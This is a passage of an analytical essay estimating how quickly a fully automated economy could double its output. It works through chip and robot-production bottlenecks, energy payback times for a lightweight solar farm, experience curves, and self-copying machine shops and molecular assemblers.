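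Binder applied the same reasoning to the 400 industries in his model, with separate delays for buildings and equipment, which have roughly equal weight in a fast-growing economy. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because the first materials are tied up from the start but the last arrive just before the factory opens. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took 168 days to build, so its effective delay was about three months, but most factories take one to two years. With delays of three months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.70. With two years for buildings and six months for equipment, it falls to 0.46.

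For his combined estimate, Binder doubled the cost of mining and fossil fuels and assumed delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The economy then doubled in 1.2 years with normal stops for maintenance (a growth rate of 0.59 a year) and in nine months with none (0.95 a year). This estimate still assumes a $30,000 robot and an economy that reinvests all its output. When he let people consume part of the output, with the share set by a standard economic model of saving, the doubling time with maintenance stops rose from 1.2 to 2.2 years.

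### Cheap parts that stop everything

The tables measure goods in dollars and can hide physical shortages because they group different products together. A dollar spent on electronics may buy a simple sensor or an advanced processor, and a factory that needs the processor can't use more sensors instead. The price level itself doesn't affect the growth rate. If steel in the two-industry example cost twice as much, each machine would need twice as many dollars' worth of steel, but each steelworks would also produce twice as many dollars' worth, so the growth rate would still be 0.567.

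Suppose every machine in the two-industry example also needs one chip, which costs almost nothing, and the only chip plant can make 100 a year. The cost calculation barely changes, but the economy can build at most 100 machines a year, however many shops and steelworks it has. Once it has 1,000 machines, 100 wear out each year, so all the chips go into replacements and growth stops.

The Hoover Institution's *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2024) uses a model of supply chains to separate these two situations. In the short run, the damage from a missing input depends on the value of all the finished goods that need it. In the long run, when firms have had time to adjust, the damage depends only on the cost of the input. Binder's growth rate is a long-run figure, since each industry has already reached the right size. A slow and expensive chip industry therefore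 slows the economy's growth a little but does not stop it.

Binder used this argument when a reader suggested that chips would be the main bottleneck. He replied that chip plants are not a large part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can make up for their long lead times by building more plants. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his data.

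Binder's tables quite likely understate how much capital chip plants need. They list purchases separately for each of 398 industries, but they list capital for only about 70 broader groups, and Binder gives each industry its group's average. A chip plant therefore appears to need no more capital per dollar of sales than the rest of its group. Correcting this would probably not change the long-run growth rate much, because chips are a small industry. When Binder assumed that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, also a small industry, needed ten times as much equipment, growth fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

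A shortage would hurt most if the chip industry could not expand fast enough at any price because only a few firms can make its most precise machines. Tables of average purchases cannot rule this out. The objection is strongest for the early doublings, before there has been time to build more chip plants.

### Leaner factories and older methods

Part 1 of Binder's series assumes that robots do exactly what American workers did in 2017, in factories designed for people. Part 3 drops this assumption but still allows only methods that exist or once existed. Its central estimate is that the economy could then grow at a rate between 1 and 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months.

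The change Binder trusts most is removing everything that is there only for staff. Robots don't need offices, lunches, payroll departments or parking spaces, and an excavator without a driver doesn't need a cab. He removed offices entirely, which saved the most, and cut a tenth from the cost of process buildings and vehicles that have some provision for people. He also assumed that services such as legal and accounting work would shrink. These changes raised growth to 0.88 from 0.68, his baseline after estimating delays industry by industry.

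Another change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a sensible purchase today. But if the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, so the machine's last decades of work will hardly matter.

In the two-industry example, an owner who pays 5% interest would buy durable machines, but the economy would grow faster with less durable ones that take fewer resources to make. Suppose engineers can make a machine with 20% less steel and machine-shop labour, but 20% of these machines wear out each year instead of 10%. Interest and wear on the durable machine cost the owner 5% + 10%, or 15% of its price each year. For the less durable machine, they cost 0.8 × (5% + 20%), or 20% of the durable machine's price. But it takes only 1.2 of the less durable machines to make one new machine a year, instead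 of 1.5. The economy therefore grows at 1/1.2 − 0.2, or 0.63 a year, compared with 1/1.5 − 0.1, or 0.57, with durable machines.

How much lighter real equipment could get is uncertain. Foundations have to carry their load and power lines have to carry their current, so neither can get much lighter. For his more ambitious case, Binder used limits that the AI model Claude had estimated for each kind of equipment, not limits based on measurements.

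Using tables that go back to 1947, he also found that the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since then. Over that period, companies replaced expensive workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital needed to make each ton of steel. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of today's wage, so the older, labour-heavy methods could become the better choice. A steel mill with fifty cheap robots and simple equipment might grow faster than one with five robots and a lot of machinery.

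Nobody made robots or modern computers in 1947, so an economy can't return entirely to that year's production methods. Binder found 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across at least some of the years 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and had a computer choose the best method for each from those years. For heavy materials, it tended to choose methods from the earliest years.

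| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without provision for staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with older methods for goods that can be compared in tons or kilowatt-hours | 1.12 | 7 months |
| 2017 methods without provision for staff, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, without provision for staff, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

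The seven-month figure is the best supported, because a ton of aluminium in 1947 is much the same as a ton in 2017. The fastest figures also compare machinery by inflation-adjusted price, which is a doubtful measure of whether a 1987 machine tool can do the work of a 2017 one. Older methods are also restrictive, because a factory that uses the 1972 recipe for a metal has to use 1972 construction methods as well.

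Delays matter more at these speeds. Binder assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory waiting and that no job takes longer than it has taken the fastest builders so far. Some waits would remain even then, since making an advanced chip now takes about 90 days, a large part of a four-month doubling time.

Binder didn't recalculate the effects of scarce ore and oil for these faster economies, and the doubling time of four to eight months again applies only if all output goes into growth. If half went to houses, weapons or anything else that doesn't make more machines, doubling would take roughly eight to seventeen months.

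## The first doublings from today's economy

Binder's doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but not enough machine tools, metals and robots, so its output would not double in the first year after full automation. In the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery's share of output is sixteen times what it is today, so even if total output stayed the same, the machinery industry would have to double four times.

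### Why the first doubling is the slowest

Suppose the earlier two-industry economy also supplies consumers. It again has 300 machines, but 240 of them make consumer goods. The other 60, in machine shops and steelworks, build 40 new machines a year. Thirty of those replace worn-out machines, which leaves 10 to expand the total by about 3% a year.

Now suppose people keep consuming the same amount and all 10 extra machines go to the shops and steelworks. A year later, 70 machines build almost 47 new ones and 31 wear out, so the surplus rises from 10 to nearly 16. If this continues, the total number of machines doubles in 5.1 years, doubles again in another 1.9 years and doubles a third time in another 1.5. Later doublings approach 1.2 years, the figure for an economy without consumers. The production methods never change, but at the start most new machines only replace old ones.

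### An automated sector inside the old economy

Investors could also build up an automated industry alongside the old economy. Binder's series includes a simple model of this. Let K be the value of the automated sector's capital. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at the von Neumann growth rate g. The old economy produces Y a year and contributes a fixed share s of that as new equipment. Then

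dK/dt = gK + sY

If the automated sector starts from nothing, the solution is

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose it takes c dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year. The automated sector matches the old economy, and so doubles total output, when K = cY. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + cg/s)

The time t depends weakly on the share s, which appears only inside the logarithm, and strongly on the growth rate g, which also divides the whole expression. The next table gives t in years for c = 3, which is roughly right for the United States.

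| Growth rate of the automated sector (g) | 13% of output invested | 1% invested | 0.1% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 a year | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

At a growth rate of 0.6, investing a tenth as much delays the match by less than four years. Binder estimates that reaching it would take about five years with 13% of output invested and about twelve with 0.1%. He treats 13% as a rough upper limit because the United States now puts that share of its output into buildings, equipment and housing. Most of the rest is consumer goods and services that an automated factory couldn't use.

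This model treats a dollar of investment as if it could buy whatever the automated sector needs. It leaves out the possibility that investors want more machine tools than the old economy can make.

### The fastest route through 71 industries

To include such shortages, Binder divided the US economy into 71 industries and had a computer search for the fastest route to the best mix. In his model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's equipment to use and what new equipment to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Binder assumes that consumption and foreign trade stay at today's level and that robots can do all the work from the first day.

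Machinery and metal production double within months, because both industries are tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries, because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves fewer resources to divert from elsewhere, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything else needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities to measure the size of the whole economy.

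If equipment runs round the clock and starts work as soon as it is finished, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. The next two doublings take 1.4 and 1.1 years. With today's working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

Construction lags and consumption slow this down. The next table shows the years until electricity output first doubles if the planner can invest only up to a given share of output and must keep consumption at or above today's level. Equipment runs round the clock in every case.

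| Limit on investment | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. With half of output invested and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make equipment can't expand faster.

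Tearing down old buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most, even at an unrealistically high recovery rate. The country has roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and a lot of it is housing.

These times are optimistic in that real investors would not follow the best possible plan and would need time to learn how to build automated factories. But by the time AI can run such factories, the economy may already have shifted somewhat towards making more machinery and robots, which would shorten the first doubling. The model also excludes any improvement on 2017 production methods.

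### How many robots the world makes now

In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million in roughly four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Actual production is still tiny, and estimates of it differ. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (Counterpoint Research) gives a total of 16,000 for that year. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000 from the research firm Omdia.

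Output has grown quickly since then. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). For the first half of the year, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026).

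A Chinese industry committee claims a much higher number, with China alone shipping more than 40,000 humanoids in those six months (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The committee may be using a broader definition of a humanoid, but even its count is tiny compared with 20 million.

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics in the first half of 2026. Retail, theme parks and other public places drove the growth in the third quarter. Sales to these customers show how quickly companies can assemble humanoids, but not whether the robots could replace workers.

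Forecasts for 2030 depend mainly on whether robots become useful enough to cause a rush of orders. IDC (2026) expects ordinary growth to take shipments past 510,000 a year. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million, which starts from 90,000 in 2026. Judging by Counterpoint's count, 90,000 looks too high, because to reach it companies would have to ship more than three times as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third.

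*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines how many humanoid robots the world could be making a year by the end of 2030. It assumes that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Humanoids a year around 2030 | Conditions | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 510,000 | Ordinary market growth | IDC |
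| 1.2 million | Ordinary market growth | Bank of America |
| 1.5 to 3 million | Surge in demand, "clearly achievable" | Denain and Rivière |
| 5 to 10 million | Surge in demand, with parts suppliers expanding aggressively and new factories on schedule | Denain and Rivière |
| Above 15 million | Surge in demand, unusually good luck and probably simple hands | Denain and Rivière |

The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if no one else buys any. They think reducer output could grow ten- to thirtyfold after a surge in demand, which would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Hands as complicated as those of Tesla's Optimus could triple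 the number of reducers per robot.

Assembly plants would be a smaller problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them 40,000 to 120,000. In China, a new plant can be ready in six to nine months, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

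Binder checks his model against the range of 5 to 15 million. He counts all the robots in existence, while Denain and Rivière estimate yearly production, so their figures must first be converted to a total. If production grew smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 5 or 10 million three years later, and kept growing at the same rate, the world would have made between 13 and 28 million robots after four years, a range that includes Binder's 20 million. Denain and Rivière also leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which should speed up later production.

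Both estimates assume that robots can do most manual work. Their agreement makes it more believable that factories could then produce robots this fast.

Binder's assumed price of $30,000 per robot also looks reasonable. Fortune reports that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and that Bank of America expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. A robot with hands good enough for skilled work may cost more.

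### Whether advanced chips would hold everything up

Several readers of Binder's series expected chips to be the main bottleneck. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. A new chip plant takes years to build, and engineers then have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out why some chips fail. An AI could analyse the results faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to go through those steps.

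Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and his own assumptions allow a rough check. If an eight-chip server replaces 130 workers, replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about 1.2 million servers, with ten million chips. They would cost a little over $500 billion, which is expensive but far from impossible. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, the country would need a billion chips, and chip production would probably limit the pace of automation for years.

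Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt found in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people limits how fast chip manufacturing can grow. They consider a significant expansion plausible, but think it unlikely that expanding production alone would allow more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. That limit is very high for replacing workers. Binder uses an estimate of a thousand trillion operations a second for the brain, so a working year of 2,000 hours comes to about 7 × 10²¹ operations, and 10³⁶ operations would be enough for more than 100 trillion working years. The limit matters more for forecasts in which creating the AI takes enormous amounts of computing.

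But chips are already scarce. The technology newsletter Stratechery quotes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as saying that its cloud customers see its chips, not electricity, as their bottleneck, and that they had planned their power supply five or six years ahead. Stratechery blames the shortage on TSMC investing too little. If that is right, it supports Binder, because more money would eventually relieve the shortage, though only after new plants are finished.

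Chip supply could easily delay the first doubling or two, when automated factories would have to compete with every other buyer for the output of existing chip plants. Robots and factory equipment could use older kinds of chip, which more companies can make, for simple control, but the AI that directs them would still need advanced chips. A permanent bottleneck seems less likely, unless AI workers need far more computing than Binder assumes.

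### The economists' case for slow growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to US output over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the average saving on that work. If AI cut the cost of 5% of all work by a fifth, for example, the gain would be 1%. This method has the advantage of starting from tasks AI has been shown to do and savings researchers have measured.

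Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. He notes that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The share of work that AI can do has clearly grown since 2023, so the 1% figure is probably too low. But most of that progress has been in work on computers, and the economists' other arguments apply even to much better AI.

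One obstacle is that some tasks resist automation and hold back all the rest, the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. Suppose production consists of 20 tasks, each done by 5 of 100 workers, and every product needs all 20. If machines take over 19 tasks at no cost, output can't rise until more people do the last one.

Binder answers that the other 95 people can move to that task, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. He expects people to have found a way to automate the last task by then.

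The argument works only if the displaced workers can learn the remaining task. If that task is wiring high-voltage equipment and only one in ten of them can do it safely, the number of people on the task rises from 5 to 14.5, and output grows 2.9-fold, or about one and a half doublings, instead of twentyfold. If people still have to do four of the 20 tasks, the limit falls from twentyfold to fivefold. High wages and AI instruction would draw more people into the work over time, but training takes longer than the model's later doublings.

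Another objection is that firms usually take years to adopt a new technology, because they have to redesign their processes, replace equipment that still works and train their staff. Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone rapid growth. He considers a delay of a few years negligible, since nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also argues that such an AI would join a firm much like a skilled employee, and that people have already adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet.

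That comparison is more convincing for software than for factories. Anyone with an internet connection can start using a chatbot in minutes, whereas a foundry has to buy, install and test its robots. Counterpoint once expected manufacturing, logistics and carmaking to take 72% of new humanoids in 2027, but in the first half of 2026 manufacturing and logistics together took only 18%. Slow diffusion could be an advantage for an oracle's holder, however, because a holder who acts on the advice immediately gains on every rival who waits.

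Binder's calculation assumes no new ideas, so it isn't affected by some economists' expectation that growth will slow because new ideas get harder to find. A reader of his series objected that output can't grow faster than people's desire for more goods. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand should therefore last for at least three doublings, even without counting government orders for weapons. Governments could also restrict the build-out to less than the production methods allow.

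Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder thought Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair because Binder's replies do not settle whether many physical jobs will still require people.

### Starting as a company or as a state

A single company could fund the smaller starting shares in the simple model. Tesla invested $5.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, or about $23 billion a year, which is 0.08% of a $30 trillion economy. If a company put that much each year into a fully automated sector growing at 0.6 a year, the sector would be worth about $730 billion after five years and would match the US economy after about thirteen. Getting the first factory to copy itself would take additional years.

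A small buyer also has an advantage that the 71-industry model leaves out. A country that wants to double its stock of machine tools has to wait for the machine-tool industry to grow, but a small company can buy the mix of equipment it needs from existing suppliers. It would face a shortage only once its orders became large compared with what those suppliers can make, or once other investors began placing similar orders.

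A state that can direct its whole economy could invest 13% of output or more from the start. It could also hold down consumption, move scarce chips and machine tools to the industries that need them most, and order factories to run at night. But the first doubling would still be slow. On the model's fastest route, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real country would hold consumption flat for that long.

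Wartime production gives some idea of how fast output can grow under state direction. According to Denain and Rivière, US output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it, doubling about every eight months. Tank production grew 4.5-fold a year. But these were single products, and the government raised their output partly by converting car factories, so the economy as a whole grew far more slowly. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, even with huge government funding.

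Faster construction would also shorten the doubling time. The effective lag is about half the building time, so a factory that takes two years to build has a lag of about one year. At that lag, with half of output invested, electricity output would double in 5.8 years. A state that builds as fast as China, in six to nine months, would need about four years. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data for his growth calculations, but he expects somewhat faster growth there than in the United States because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

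In the simple model, the automated sector's size at any moment is proportional to the share invested. A state that invests 13% of US output would therefore have about 170 times as much automated capital as the company while both grew at the same rate. To match the state, the company would have to start about eight and a half years earlier or copy its factories faster.

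## How far better technology could shorten the doubling time

Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes production methods that exist or once did. The owners of an automated economy would want better methods, and an oracle could design them. If machines stay at roughly their present size, energy is the easiest limit to calculate, because every factory needs it and physics sets the minimum energy that many processes require.

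### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

A thousand such panels produce 10,000 MJ a day, enough to make 100 more, so their number can grow by at most 10% a day. In general, if the payback time is τ, the growth rate g can't exceed 1/τ and the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693τ, which is about a week for these panels. The doubling time can be shorter than the payback time because each new panel immediately starts powering the production of others. Any energy that goes to other uses slows growth.

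In Part 4 of his series, published in June 2026, Binder calculated payback times from the same 2017 tables, again assuming robot labour, round-the-clock factories and no provision for staff. If the whole economy ran on electricity from solar farms like today's, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to duplicate itself. The economy could then double no faster than every 13 months, or about every 17 months once its other needs were included. The machine-tool industry could replace its own output capacity in about a month.

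Fossil fuels would allow a doubling in about seven months but would cause enormous carbon emissions. Even free energy would only shorten the doubling time to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### A solar farm that lasts one year

Engineers can reduce the payback time by making materials with less energy or by using less material. Energy use per tonne can't fall much further, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of effort have barely changed that ratio. Using less material can save much more. Most of the weight of today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors, and a fast-growing economy has little need for equipment that durable.

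With help from the AI model Claude, Binder designed a solar farm to last only one year. Its panels are plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would roll out over the ground and staple down. Two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. A square metre of panel takes 4.08 MJ to make. At a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts on average over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in 4,080,000/40 = 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

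A factory also needs power at night and may be far from the panels, so the next table adds batteries and a 1,000 km power line.

| Part of the system | Energy to build it (MJ per watt delivered) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.900 | 10.4 |

The batteries turn iron ore into iron as they charge and back into rust as they discharge. They waste almost half the energy that passes through them, but the ore costs almost nothing, and at this distance they save energy overall. Without them, the line would have to carry the midday peak and stand idle at night, so its conductor would need about 2.5 times as much metal.

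If every material took only the minimum energy that physics allows, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

### Adding the factories and the delays

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories. That energy matters far more in a fast-growing economy, where most factories are new and have made little so far.

Binder estimates that an aluminium-smelting pot built to last a year takes 2.63 terajoules to build, and that the aluminium it makes in that year takes 61.6. Building the pot therefore adds only about 4% to the energy cost of the metal. But if the number of pots grows at a rate g per day, their average age is 1/g days, so the energy used to build them is spread over less metal. A pot takes about 16 days (365 × 2.63/61.6) to use as much energy for smelting as went into building it, so building the pots adds a fraction 16g to the metal's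 energy cost. If g is 5.4% a day, that is 86%.

Binder did this for all 36 processes that the solar system needs. Its payback time becomes 10.4 + 154g days, and since growth can't exceed the inverse of the payback time,

g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 a day, which means doubling in 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise this to 16.

| Design | Direct payback (days) | Shortest doubling with factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
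|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the factory, no batteries | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Next to the factory, with batteries | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Transport adds more delay, but Binder found the limit stays between about ten days and a month even if materials spend twelve days in transit at every step. Heavier factories have about as large an effect. When he assumed factories need as much capital as today's, the limit for the last design rose from 13 days to 32, without counting any delays.

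### Why the whole economy would probably double more slowly

These figures are limits on the energy supply, so they do not predict how fast an economy would grow. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips might not, because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. He has no comparable calculation for them.

An advanced chip now takes 90 days to make. In that time, an economy that doubles every 16 days grows almost fiftyfold, so chip plants would have to start work on nearly fifty times as many chips as the economy needs at the time. Unless chip-making became much faster, growth would have to slow down.

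Some parts of the solar power system are also unproven. Laboratory cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency, but nobody makes them on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Claude estimated the factories' weights and building times, and no one has built prototypes to check these estimates. An oracle might produce a better design, but people or robots would still have to leave the film outside to see how long it lasts.

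A reader of Forethought's note argued that a solar-powered factory could never copy itself in less than a year, because today's panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The reader later accepted that lighter panels could do better, but expected fragility to set the limit, since a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless. That worry is reasonable for a thin film held down by staples. Long cloudy spells are also a problem, because the batteries are only meant to last through the night and a smelter can't shut down for a week.

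Scarce elements would become a problem later. A system delivering 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's present power use, would need 9.1 million tons of iodine, but known reserves are only 6.3 million. It would also need more caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply the iodine, and a different perovskite could avoid the need for caesium. But at 16 days per doubling, growth from today's power use to 100 terawatts would take only about 40 days, so these alternatives would have to be ready in advance.

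### Learning from experience

Binder's solar farm assumes decades of engineering progress. Experience curves give a rough idea of how quickly an industry might make such progress. They describe how cost commonly falls by about the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates for several sectors in their note for Forethought.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
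|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count research spending instead of units produced, and the investment firm behind the robot figure did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar infer that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If robots and the machines that make them take half the resources to build, the same industry can build twice as many.

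Small differences in this number have large effects. If the doubling time starts at a year and the growth rate then doubles four times, the doubling time falls to about 23 days.

| Doublings per step | Years to reach 23-day doubling | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 16-fold |
| 3 | 5.6 | 4,096-fold |
| 5 | 9.4 | About a million-fold |

If growth started from the whole economy, reaching the middle and lower rows would require an industry far larger than today's, so growth might run out of land or energy before then. A holder starting with one small factory would have more room to grow.

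The inference also depends on why products get cheaper. Experience curves measure cost, which includes wages. American companies have often cut costs by replacing workers with machinery, which is why the economy's maximum rate of self-copying has fallen since 1947. Engineers in an automated economy would try to save machinery instead, but past cost data don't show how well they would succeed.

Construction lags weaken the effect further. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold the robots back.

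They also extended the curves until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for about 100 trillion robots. Depending on the curve, the doubling time fell to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, so the curves have to flatten at some point. Even a few hours is too fast for Binder's long-distance solar system, which could not double in less than 2.4 days with perfectly efficient materials.

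More capable AI might learn faster from each robot. A reader of Forethought's note expected this to make the learning curve steeper. A co-author replied that if an AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would reach a given cost after 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, then continue along the same curve. The reader gave the example of a rope bridge. Modern engineers can get one right on the first attempt because they understand the physics, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The co-author accepted that AI could gain a similar advantage from better methods. This matters most where good theory can replace trials, as in designing a beam, and least where engineers can learn only by waiting for something to wear out.

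### Fruit flies, rats and duckweed

Davidson and Hadshar also used animals to estimate how fast doubling could eventually become. They chose animals with brains because bacteria, some of which double in hours, are too simple to rebuild an economy. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes a week to become an adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. A rat population takes about six weeks to double in good conditions.

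The note calls a doubling time of days or weeks an upper bound on speed. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as machines can move faster than a cheetah. One author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. Machines might double faster than flies, but they might also double more slowly, because flies can't build the machines that make everything else.

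Flies also depend on food that plants have already made, much as the laboratory robots depended on ready-made motors. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better comparison because it grows on sunlight and simple nutrients, and it can double in a few days. It shows that a solar-powered system can copy itself much faster than today's solar panels can. But duckweed doesn't have to smelt metal, send electricity across a country or make computer chips. Living things are therefore good evidence that physics allows rapid copying, but we can infer little from them about how fast an industry made of steel and silicon could copy itself.

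### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

Flies multiply faster than rats partly because they are small, and smaller machines could also copy themselves faster. Suppose an engineer shrinks a lathe to a fifth of its length, width and height. If the cutting tool still moves at the same speed, it crosses a proportionally smaller part in a fifth of the time. The small lathe cuts only a 25th as much metal per hour, but it weighs a 125th as much, so it can process its own weight five times as fast.

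In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman (2024) used this effect to design a machine shop that fits into a one-metre cube. It would weigh about 50 kg and contain a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools. An AI in a distant data centre would control them. Feynman estimated from the prices of machine tools that one machinist would need about a year to build the tools for a full-sized shop, and a professional machinist agreed.

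The small shop works five times as fast because of its size and another four times as fast because it runs day and night, but Feynman assumes that the robot's clumsiness doubles the time. The shop would therefore copy itself in 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. A full-sized shop with the same robots would need half a year, long enough for the small shops to double five times, to 32 times their original number. The best plan would be to do most of the copying at the small size and build larger shops only at the end.

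Some equipment works less well when made smaller. Electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of the machine, and small ovens lose heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that a steel mill needs to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for 100 small shops. One mill could serve about 15,000 of them, but the mill itself would not get the fivefold gain in speed.

The five-week estimate also leaves out making the hardest parts. Each new shop starts from a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies. Even with its own steel mill, the system would import about a kilogram per shop of other materials and "vitamin" parts, which it can't make itself. Feynman imagines a billion shops on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which would require a million tons of these imports. A commenter objected that steel is easy to make and that most of the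 effort goes into the imports. This is a serious weakness, because electronics factories would also have to double every five weeks.

Each shop uses 3 kilowatts continuously, and doubling in five weeks would also require a power supply that repays the energy used to build it in about seven weeks or less. Today's solar farms are far too slow for that, but Binder's one-year design would be fast enough. Shrinking the machines much further would eventually mean replacing lathes and castings with machines that place individual molecules.

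## Molecular manufacturing and biological replicators

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products with program-controlled machines that place individual molecules. These machines would be about as small as useful machines can get, so they should gain the most from the effect that makes small machine shops fast. If the method worked, a seed factory might fit on a desk, and the holder would need a laboratory instead of a construction site to make the first one. Nobody has made such a factory, and scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone could.

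### From a floating assembler to a desktop factory

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), imagined "replicating assemblers" that would build products and copies of themselves. According to Freitas and Merkle, his assembler was a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape made of a bumpy polymer molecule would direct the arm, much as von Neumann's tape directs his constructor. Conveyors would bring in small groups of atoms, and the arm would press each group against the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction would bond it.

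Drexler assumed a million of these operations a second. Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, process almost a million molecules a second. The arm would also be fast because it is small, like a small lathe. It would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm and could swing 50 million times as often, so a million movements a second would be slow for it.

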